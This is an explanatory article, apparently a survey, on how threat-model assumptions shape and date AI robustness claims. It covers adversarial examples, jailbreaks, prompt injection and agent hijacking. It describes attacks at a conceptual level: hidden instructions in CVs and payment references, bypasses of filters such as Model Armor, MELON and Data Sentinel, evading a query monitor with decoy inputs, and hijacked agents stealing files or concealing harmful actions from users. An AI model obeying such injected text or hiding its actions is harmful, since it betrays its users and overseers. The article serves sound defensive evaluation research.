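# Threat-Model Assumptions in AI Robustness Claims and How They Become Outdated

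## What does a claim of robustness assert?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of the early work concerned spam. In 2004, researchers pointed out that spammers could get past the learning filters then in use by padding their messages with innocent words. About ten years later, others showed that small, calculated changes to a picture could cause gross errors in neural networks, the technology behind most present-day AI. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences, usually with a claim that some system is robust, meaning that it continues to behave as intended while somebody tries to make it misbehave. Such claims now cover chatbots and AI agents (systems that act for a user, for instance by sending email) as well as image classifiers. What each claim asserts depends on which system and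 which attackers it covers, and on how its makers checked it.

### Systems and the attacks on them

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, or weights, that a training process has fitted to data. The part of a banking app that reads the handwritten amount on a cheque is a model. People usually use a model as part of a system, which is the model together with its filters, prompts, tools, interface and account rules. A bank's chat assistant, for example, might consist of a language model, a page of the bank's standing instructions, a filter on the replies, a link to the customer's account and a login. An attack can fail against one system and succeed against another that uses the same model, so a claim about "the model" is often too vague to check. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop users or outsiders from obtaining harmful behaviour from a system. The bank's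 reply filter is a safeguard if it is meant to withhold other customers' details.

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters on purpose to make a model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions the best-known case, a doctored stop sign that a vision model reads as a speed limit sign.

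With language models the attacks are mostly made of words, and the main distinction is whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put it, the user works against the intent of the model's designer. A pupil who talks a homework tutor into writing the essay that its makers told it never to write has jailbroken it. In a prompt injection an outsider works against the intent of the user, by hiding instructions in material that the model will read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV, telling the recruiter's screening software to pass it. (Usage varies. Vassilev and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to some attacks by the user as well, and call the hidden-CV kind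 "indirect".)

Testers usually report results as an attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automatic, counts as successful. If 200 applicants doctor their CVs and the software wrongly passes 30, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on choices about what counts as success, which attacks to include and how many tries an attacker gets. If a safeguard fails once in a hundred tries, its attack success rate per try is 1%, but a user who tries a hundred times against the same safeguard gets through with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, if the tries are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often use such different quantities to conclude which system is safer.

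### The threat model

A threat model is the set of assumptions made about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, groups these assumptions under the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker's goals determine what counts as a successful attack. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may care a great deal about malicious programs that are classified as harmless and very little about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious. The attacker's knowledge can range from nothing about the model's internals to everything, including its weights. Capabilities cover what the attacker can change and by how much, as well as access and resources such as time, money and computing power. For image classifiers, the usual restriction is that the altered image must stay close to the original, for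 instance that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. Carlini and colleagues concede that this restriction matches real-world threats poorly, but they defend it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails even under this restriction will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

They also say that a robustness claim needs a threat model because a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, "this classifier is robust" can be read in two ways. If the attacker may do anything, including swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog or tampering with the weights, the claim is false before anyone runs a test. If the defender may dismiss each successful attack as outside the claim's intended scope, no experiment can count against it. Writing down the threat model beforehand rules out both readings.

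Even a well-stated claim is easier to refute than to confirm. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that one observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Even after a thousand failed attacks, a single successful one could still refute a claim of robustness.

### The form of a claim

A full robustness claim has the form "system S keeps property P against every attacker in set A, supported by evidence E." The threat model defines A. A hypothetical spam filter illustrates the four parts.

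| Part | The spam filter's claim |
|---|---|
| System S | Version 4 of the filter, on the firm's own mail server, at the factory strictness setting |
| Property P | At most 2% of spam messages reach the inbox |
| Attackers A | Spammers who cannot see the filter's parameters, who may change up to ten words in a message, and who may send trial messages to an account of their own to see what arrives |
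| Evidence E | Testers took 5,000 known spam messages, ran a program that swapped up to ten words in each for synonyms, and saw 60 get through (1.2%) |

The word "every" means that the claim covers not only the spammer who swaps synonyms as the testers did, but any spammer who stays within the ten-word limit and cannot see the parameters, including one who uses a method nobody has thought of yet. The firm could have made a weaker claim by limiting A to spammers who use today's published tools. A brochure with the claim "blocks 98% of spam" omits A entirely.

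S, P and A fix what the claim means, and the evidence, E, is the reason to believe it. The same distinction applies to claims about software in general, which *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines as statements about a system that can be evaluated for truth and are supported by arguments from objective evidence. A claim can be true even if it was poorly tested, and it can turn out to be false after months of testing.

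### Worst-case loss

For image classifiers, researchers can write the quantity behind such a claim as a formula. The version in Carlini and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Bigl[\,\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),\,y)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary input, say a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. $(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}$ means that the pair comes from $\mathcal{X}$, the distribution of inputs the model will receive. The model is $f$, $x'$ is the attacker's altered version of the photograph, and $f(x')$ is the model's answer to it. The loss $L$ is a number for how bad that answer is compared with $y$. $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$ measures how far $x'$ is from $x$, and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the limit on that distance. The $\max$ is the loss from the most damaging alteration of each photograph within the limit, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of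 these losses over all photographs.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of photographs for which at least one permitted alteration produces a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is 1 minus that share, or the share for which the answer is right under every permitted alteration.

In the formula, $f$ stands for the system, $L$ for the property, and $\mathcal{D}$ and $\epsilon$ for what the attackers may do. There is no term for the attacker's knowledge. The maximum runs over every permitted alteration, however hard it would be to find, which amounts to assuming an attacker who always finds the worst one. A low worst-case loss therefore also implies a low loss against attackers who know little, but testing against only such attackers cannot show that the worst-case loss is low.

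The maximum also makes the quantity hard to measure, because a worst case can't be estimated from a sample as easily as an average can. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't sample at random. Checking every permitted alteration of a picture is in general computationally intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes, so testers run an attack and report what it finds.

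There is no agreed $\mathcal{D}$ for language models, since a jailbreak need not resemble any ordinary request. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a looser counterpart with three components: a criterion for which responses count as harmful, a distribution over the harmful requests of interest, and the conditions under which the attacker works. These components, together with the rule for counting tries, define the probability that the attack success rate estimates.

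### Why attacks give a ceiling and proofs give a floor

Suppose an attack makes a model misclassify 30 of the 100 photographs in a test set. The model's robust accuracy is then at most 70%. The attack failed on the other 70, but adversarial examples that it missed may exist for some of them. If a better attack succeeds on 20 more, the upper bound drops to 50%. Further attacks can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

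A proof works from the other side. If a mathematician or a program proves for 40 of the photographs that no permitted alteration changes the model's correct answer, the robust accuracy is at least 40%, whatever attacks anyone invents later. With $b$ for the share that attacks have spoiled, $c$ for the share that proofs cover and $r$ for the true robust accuracy,

$$c \le r \le 1-b.$$

*SoK* (2020), a survey of such proofs, describes attack and verification as approaching the true value from two sides, one overestimating it and the other underestimating it. (For error rates and attack success rates everything turns round: the measured figure is a floor under the worst case.)

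*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured both sides on the same networks. Given enough time, its program either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The table shows three of the paper's results for classifiers of handwritten digits, converted from error to robust accuracy. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

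| Network and limit | Ceiling from a standard attack | Floor from earlier proofs | Result of Tjeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, limit 0.1 | 95.89% | 94.18% | exactly 95.62% |
| Same design, trained for limit 0.4 | 60.78% | 37.51% | exactly 51.02% |
| Network with one hidden layer, limit 0.1 | 88.49% | 65.23% | between 69.19% and 85.64% |

In the first row, the attack alone gave a close estimate of the robust accuracy. In the second, it overstated the robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points, although the authors describe it as a strong attack. In the third, the program ran out of time on some digits, and a wide gap remains. These networks are small, and proofs get much harder as networks grow. Proofs also cover only the inputs checked.

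When there is no guaranteed floor, a robustness claim depends on how hard the testers attacked. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. They re-tested published image defences with stronger attacks under fixed limits on the size of the change. One defence, which cleans up each picture before classifying it, fell from 75% accuracy to 0%, and another fell from 75% to below 10%. A third, which trains the model on adversarial examples, started at 47% and barely changed. A modest starting figure did not guarantee that a defence would hold up, since two others fell from 36% to below 1% and from 15% to 0%.

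Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to detect weak evaluations in advance. They slightly alter a defended network so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then run the original evaluation's attack on the altered network. If the attack fails to find these examples, it is broken. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this check.

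Most robustness claims about today's large systems give only an upper bound on robustness. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, and that developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work.

### Attacks outside the threat model

Suppose researchers claim that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, and an attacker beats it with a larger change or one measured in a different way. Carlini and colleagues hold that this is "not a break of the defense", because the claim did not cover such attacks. They still call the finding important and useful, since it may show that the defence is of limited use in practice.

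Cryptographers faced the same situation in the 1990s. DFC, one of the ciphers competing to become the Advanced Encryption Standard, came with a proof that, under a particular mathematical model, one of its components protected it against certain attacks. Other researchers used attacks outside that model against weakened versions of DFC and against ciphers of the same type. According to *Status Report on the First Round*, NIST's account of the competition, this called the value of the proof into question. No one had found an error in it. DFC's designers conceded that "provable security is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that the proof still had some value.

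A robustness claim can be true even if its set A leaves out the attackers people are worried about. A defender can always make the claim true by keeping A small enough.

### Three ways a claim fails

The spam filter's claim can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

*The evidence never supported the claim.* A month after release, an outside researcher tests the filter within the firm's own limits: ten words, no view of the parameters, trial messages allowed. She watches which trial messages arrive and chooses her next words accordingly, rather than swapping in synonyms blindly. Of the same 5,000 messages, 2,000 (40%) get through. Neither the filter nor the world has changed since release. The claim was false when the firm published it, because the testers' 1.2% was only a lower bound on the true figure. The firm has to withdraw the number. Carlini and colleagues take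 the same view of the equivalent case in research: if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced it to 80%, the figure to cite is 80%, and the original result is wrong.

*The system changed.* Suppose instead that the claim was true. Customers complain about lost invoices, so the firm relaxes the strictness setting. Later it adds a language model that reads the blocked messages and releases any that seem important. A spammer can now write text addressed to that language model, a route of attack that did not exist during testing. The old claim may still be true of version 4 at its factory setting, but the firm no longer uses that configuration. The evidence doesn't apply to the new system, so the firm has to test again.

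*Real attackers now exceed the assumed ones.* In this case the filter has not changed and the claim, read literally, is still true. But spammers have started using cheap language models to rewrite whole messages, going beyond the ten-word limit the claim assumed, or a former employee has leaked the parameters. Inboxes fill up with spam, yet repeating the old test would give the same reassuring result. The firm therefore needs a new threat model before it designs new tests.

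All three look the same to someone reading the inbox, and it is easy to confuse unsupported evidence with stronger attackers. Suppose somebody invents a cleverer way of choosing the ten words two years after release. Attackers have improved, but the claim covered *every* spammer within the limits, so the new trick shows that it was false all along. If the firm had limited A to the tools available at release, the same trick would fall outside the threat model, and the claim would be true but out of date.

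The findings of Nasr and colleagues on language models raise this sorting problem. They broke 12 published defences. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and for most the rate rose above 90%. They used established methods, adapted to each defence, which suggests that the original evidence was too weak from the start. But they also used a great deal of computing power. If a defence was claimed to hold only against attackers with small computing budgets, the result would show how narrow that claim was without refuting it.

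## What is the attacker assumed to know and control?

Researchers usually describe an attacker's access as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box attackers can differ greatly in what they are able to do. One might be a fraudster who gets three tries at a face-recognition login and sees only "accepted" or "rejected". Another might have an encrypted copy of the same model on their own phone and be able to run it a million times overnight. The second attacker may well defeat a login that resists the first, so a bank learns little from the claim that a login is "robust to black-box attack".

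It is clearer to treat each thing the attacker knows or controls as a separate permission, because real attackers have different combinations of them.

### Separate permissions

An attacker who has the weights can run a private copy of the model as often as they like without being monitored. They can usually also compute the gradient. For a picture, the gradient lists how much the loss would change if each pixel value went up slightly, so one calculation shows which way to change every pixel. Some developers publish their weights, and others risk having them leaked. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024), a critique of research on adversarial examples, describes how a misconfigured server exposed source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that serves law enforcement. An attacker could have used them to download information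 about the company's models.

An attacker who can see a model's output scores has less than full access. A classifier typically calculates a score for every label before it picks one, and a language model does the same for every possible next word or piece of a word. The scores show the attacker whether a change has brought the model closer to a mistake, even when the final answer stays the same. With enough queries, the attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing the input one number at a time and seeing how the score moves. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a single gradient takes about 150,000 queries this way, though later methods need far fewer. The email security company Proofpoint accidentally exposed its model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. According to Eykholt and colleagues, researchers sent it many emails, collected the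 scores, and used them to train a copy of the model that they could then attack with full access.

Many attackers see only the final label or text, so they learn much less from each query, and the number of queries matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues note that on standard image benchmarks, white-box attacks generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks that need over 100,000 queries are not unusual.

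An attacker with data similar to the model's training data may not need to query the model. They can train a substitute, use their full access to it to craft adversarial examples, and send those to the real target, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) compiled published results for undefended image classifiers in their survey, *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*. The best attack of this kind, which required the target's own training data and training method, succeeded 93% of the time on average, against 99% for an attack that could query the target and see its labels. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different limits on how far they could change an image.

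Knowledge of the filters and other defences is separate from knowledge of the model. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden dummy request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction behind it probably came from a document rather than the user. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without using knowledge of it, and 95% of the time when they gave the attacker its full details.

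Outside testers sometimes get this permission. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave two government bodies several early versions of the filters it uses against jailbreaks. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, confirms that it received non-public details of safeguards from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such access can lapse, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that the Institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A claim that a model was "tested by government experts" should therefore name the model and list what the experts could see.

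Finally, a threat model may let the attacker control what the model reads. The job applicant who hides text in a CV controls one document and sees no output, though they might learn that they got an interview. Tests of prompt injection often give the attacker more than that. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters, their search program received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. An applicant would not normally see those scores, but one who obtained the same filter could test and refine the hidden text on it before applying.

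An attacker may also have only partial control. Most image researchers assume that the attacker sets the pixel values directly, which someone standing in front of a camera can't do. In 2018 two fraudsters in China gained that control with a customised phone that bypassed the camera and fed pictures straight into a facial recognition system.

Some of these permissions include others. For example, an attacker who sees all the scores also knows the label, since it is the one with the highest score. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use this relation to rank what attackers know within each of four categories (the model, the data, the training and the defence), so there is no single scale from weak attackers to strong ones. None of the 83 recent papers they gathered gave the attacker any information about a defence.

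### What published attacks assume

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what each assumed. They asked whether the attacker can query the target model and adapt to its outputs, and if so, whether the model returns just a label, the scores of the few most likely labels, or all the scores. They also asked how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data, and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. These questions give 24 combinations, and the researchers found no published attack for half of them.

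The gaps include some of the most realistic cases. An attacker can easily collect plenty of pictures that somewhat resemble a company's training data, but no attack in the review was built for that situation. Only one was built for a service that returns scores for the top few labels, although many commercial services do this. Even if a developer tests such a service against every published attack, very few of those attacks will have been designed for it.

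An attack's success depends heavily on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. In a test where the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label within 10,000 queries, the best attack using only labels succeeded about 20% of the time. With access to all the scores, success was nearly perfect. In the same study, a leading attack adapted to use only the top label's score mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignored scores. More information can't make the best possible attack weaker, since an attacker can always ignore it, but the best *known* attack designed to use that information may still be poor.

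The review also found unfair comparisons. One paper introduced an attack that used four substitute models and showed that it needed fewer queries than an older attack that used none. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same four models, its average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, well below the newer attack's 1,242. A defender who had set a limit of 500 queries based on the original comparison would have set it far too high.

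Reviews of language models face the same problem. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) reports results separately by access to the weights. Under the same 16 black-box attacks, models with hidden weights and models with available weights produced newly harmful answers at almost the same rate, 20.4% and 21.2%. This fairly compares how the models respond to those attacks, but it doesn't measure what attackers could do by using the weights.

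### Which secrets a defence may keep

Cryptographers have long held that a threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, published in 1883, a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public and only a small secret, the key, stays hidden. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, including to black-box threat models, where the attacker may lack the weights but the defender should still not count on the method of defence staying secret.

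They do allow some secrets, which should meet at least two conditions. The secret must be easy to replace, so the defender can quickly generate a new one after a leak. It must also be impossible to extract, so someone who queries the system learns nothing about it. A good encryption key meets both conditions, but three things that AI developers commonly keep secret meet them less well.

The first example is a random seed, a number from which a program generates a series of random-looking values. A defence might use it to distort each picture slightly before classifying it. The seed meets both conditions if the program draws fresh randomness for every picture, but it fails the second if the program adds the same random numbers to every output, because an attacker who knows the correct output can subtract it to recover those numbers. Even a secret that meets both conditions may not protect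 much. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often find an input that works across a moderate number of random choices, and that this input will then tend to work for new ones too.

A hidden system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, is a worse candidate. The developer can reword it in minutes, but the new version has to contain much the same rules, so anyone who learned the old rules still knows most of the new ones. It also fails the second condition, because its purpose is to shape the assistant's answers, and those answers reveal something about it. For example, a customer who notices that a bank's assistant never discusses competitors has learned part of the prompt.

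An unpublished filter is hard to replace effectively and hard to keep secret. Replacing it means training another one, probably on similar data, so attacks that worked on the old filter may also work on the new one. Each blocked or accepted message also reveals a little about what the filter blocks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed Google's Model Armor, a proprietary filter, more than 90% of the time.

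They also tested Data Sentinel, which has a much better secret because its key is easy to replace. The defence instructs a model to repeat the secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as safe if the model returns the key. The attack bypassed the defence without needing the key, which the published example does not use.

Keeping a filter secret slows the attacker down. But a robustness claim that depends on this secrecy should list it as an assumption, since the claim may fail once the filter leaks.

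### What outsiders can do in practice

Kerckhoffs' principle is a rule of caution, and few companies may face the attacker it assumes. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems in industry, and reported the results in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Of the respondents, 32.8% reported that outsiders could send inputs to their system and see the outputs, but could not access the weights or training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access that a white-box attack with adversarial examples requires, but the figure rises to 34.6% if the attack does not need the weights.

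The authors also compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Attack papers that need this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | none counted | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | none counted | 15.6% |

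The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, and the table partly supports them. Most of the papers study attacks that need a number of queries that few companies set as their limit. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or no limit, which make up about 24% of the systems according to the same replies.

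Studies of actual attacks are consistent with the survey. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, report abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics. Eykholt and colleagues describe a study of a phishing detector in which the people behind the fake web pages had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query and whose gradients they don't have.

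Attackers' habits show what was enough to beat existing defences, not what they could do against better ones, because people who get what they want by misspelling a word have no reason to try anything harder. They may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. The survey relies on what practitioners know about their own systems, so it misses leaks they haven't noticed. Its respondents were mostly in Europe and North America. It excluded people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the chatbots and agents of 2026. Its authors also warn against relying on query limits in a security assessment, since anyone who runs the system can change them.

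### The case for assuming the worst, and an objection

A robustness result lasts longer when the assumed attacker is strong. If a defence really holds against someone who knows everything about it, a leaked filter or a raised query limit does not undermine the claim. A defence tested only against attackers with 50 queries and no scores must be retested whenever attackers gain more access. Another reason to assume a strong attacker, according to Nasr and colleagues, is that tests should measure the strength of the defence, not the weakness of the attacker.

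Eykholt and colleagues object that this approach tests the model apart from the system that protects it. One example is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the detector and knows at least much of the hospital's access log. One week of the log has about 82,000 entries, and Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 of them. A staff member with such access to the detector could probably bypass it, and the problem would then be the hospital's passwords and permissions rather than its model.

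Eykholt and colleagues also tested a defence that studies of isolated models leave out. Their program stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to an old one, as tends to happen while an attacker is refining a picture. Two standard attacks on a small image classifier succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor, and in 7 and 13 with it. But the monitor was easy to evade. When the attacker sent enough harmless pictures between the suspicious ones, the success rate returned to almost 100%, although the attacks needed many more queries. This kind of monitor also can't detect an attacker who does all the refining on a private copy of the model and sends only the finished picture. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary in that case.

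Testing a model alone can understate or overstate the safety of the system that contains it. Monitoring and login rules may make the system safer than the model, while other components may make it less safe, since, as *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes, attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. A developer who wants credit for monitoring should include it in the system under test and tell the testers it is there.

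### From white-box tests to black-box attackers

Developers who have tested against white-box attacks often conclude that the system is safe from black-box attacks too. Carlini and colleagues endorse the inference. Let $W$ be the set of all attacks open to someone with full knowledge of the model, and $B$ the set open to someone who can only query it. Everything in $B$ is also in $W$, because a person with the weights can choose not to look at them. If $s(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, then

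$$\max_{a\in B} s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in W} s(a).$$

In terms of true worst-case robustness, if the best possible white-box attack succeeds 2% of the time, no black-box attack can succeed more often.

But testers know only the best result among the attacks they ran, and an untried attack from $B$ may beat it. This has happened repeatedly. Some image defences use an operation such as rounding, which turns a smooth slope into a staircase. The gradient is zero on each flat step, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no direction to move in, even if the edge is very near. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that make gradients useless in ways like this. In a case study of nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year, they got round seven. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to run black-box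 attacks as well, and to treat it as a warning sign if these do better.

White-box attacks on language models are usually weak. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so the gradient often points to a change that no actual word would produce. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on these models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes an automated search that needs no gradients and matches or exceeds methods that use them. A developer who reports that a chatbot "withstood white-box attack" may therefore have given testers full access to the model but still have used some of the weaker attacks available.

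Suppose testers try to get 100 forbidden answers from a chatbot. A gradient-based attack, which needs the model's weights, gets 12 of them. A text search that sees only the chatbot's replies gets 30, including 8 of those 12. An attacker with the weights can use both methods and get 34. The success rate for white-box attackers is therefore at least 34%, and a report that gives 12% is too low even for them.

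Inferring that a less informed attacker will fail because a better informed one did also requires that the two differ only in what they know about the model. Suppose testers with full access to the weights of a bank's assistant log in as a customer and fail to make it reveal anyone else's balance. A fraudster who has never seen the weights then sends the customer one penny, with instructions to the assistant in the payment reference. If the assistant reads payment references, the fraudster controls an input that the testers did not, so the testers' result does not cover this attack.

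## What is the attacker assumed to want, and how hard does the attacker try?

A threat model has to state what the attacker wants and how much effort they will put in. A fraudster who hides instructions for a bank's assistant in a payment reference may want to see any customer's balance, see one particular customer's balance, or have money transferred to their own account. The assistant may resist some of these attacks much better than others, even though the fraudster has the same access each time. It also matters whether the fraudster sends one payment or a thousand, and whether they learn from the ones that fail.

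### Goals

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack on image classifiers: untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives a label the attacker has chosen. A shoplifter facing a camera that looks for known thieves benefits from any mistake that hides who he is, while a burglar who wants a door camera to identify him as the manager needs a targeted attack. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the best untargeted attack succeeds at least as often as the best targeted attack.

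Some attackers can also choose which case to attack. A forger who needs one bad cheque to clear can pick the one the model is most likely to get wrong. Jung and Szyller planted mislabelled pictures in a model's training data, choosing ones likely to lie near the border between two labels. With a model trained to resist adversarial examples, a small change brought back the true label for 91.10% of the planted pictures, while a standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary ones. The planted pictures are artificial, so 91% is not an estimate of what an attacker could do with real ones. But an average over a test set can hide cases that are much easier to attack than the rest.

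An attacker's chance of success against a chatbot depends on the length of the task. Somebody who wants an offensive joke for a screenshot needs one harmful answer, while somebody who wants help with a twenty-step fraud needs twenty usable ones. If each request succeeds 90% of the time, independently, the whole series succeeds only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the time. Three tries at each step raise the chance per step to 99.9% and the chance for the series to 98%, assuming the fraudster can recognise a bad answer, which a beginner often can't. A universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any forbidden request, removes most of the work of finding a new jailbreak for each step, so a claim that a chatbot has no universal jailbreak is different from a claim that it never gives a harmful answer.

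The success rate of an attempt to hijack someone else's agent depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated office. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes five tasks given to the agent through hidden instructions, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the agent ran a malicious program far more often than it stole the files, so someone deciding what to let the agent do needs the figure for each task.

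The attacker may also want to stay hidden. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply showed no sign of the action in only about half of those, so the published success rate is 8.5%. For an action that nobody can undo, such as sending out a password, 16% is the more relevant figure.

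*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives the attacker mostly harmless goals. In one scenario, an agent is booking a tutoring session, and hidden text tries to make it record somebody's blood pressure. The study uses such goals because a model that recognises theft may ignore an instruction to steal a password but still obey outsiders in other matters. The researchers add that harmless steps can combine into a harmful whole. With GLM-5.3 as the attacking model, their method hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of these scenarios, but in only 6 of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test with openly malicious goals. The AgentDojo test was also run with Google's additional defences switched on and a limit of 25 attacker queries instead of 150, so the two results don't show how much of the difference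 came from the goals.

### When harm has no fixed definition

A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but it is much harder to check whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has made attack success subjective. If a chatbot refuses 40 out of 100 forbidden requests, gives vague or wrong answers to 35, and gives useful answers to 25, the attack success rate is 60% when every answer other than a refusal counts and 25% when only useful answers count. The paper reports that many automatic judges count every answer other than a refusal.

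The judges are usually language models, and an attack on the chatbot may also cause the judge to label a harmful answer as harmless. A developer could also build the judge into the defence and block every answer it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score from that judge, even if it let through harmful answers that the judge missed.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a combined score can mislead. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but the developers of some models never tried to prevent it. Such a model may do badly without anyone attacking it, so its score mixes this design choice with its resistance to attack. Judges can also change between tests, because many are commercial models that their owners update.

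Both groups recommend narrower goals that testers can measure exactly, and Schwinn and colleagues would test each kind of harm separately. But a precise goal may not represent the harm that people care about well, and Rando and colleagues accept that an attack on a vaguely defined problem is worth demonstrating when the danger is plain. A vague definition is enough to show that a system can fail, but it is a poor basis for saying that one system fails half as often as another unless the testers applied the same rule, with the same judge, to both.

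### How many attackers are there?

A company may reasonably ask whether anyone wants to attack its model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most businesses have no immediate need for robust models. Few people have a motive to fool a model that a firm uses only internally, for instance, and robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

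They set out the trade-off in a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers, and $z$ the accuracy that the firm gives up by switching to a robust model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model gets attackers' inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. If all mistakes cost the same, and training costs are left aside, the robust model is worth having only if

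$$z < A\,p.$$

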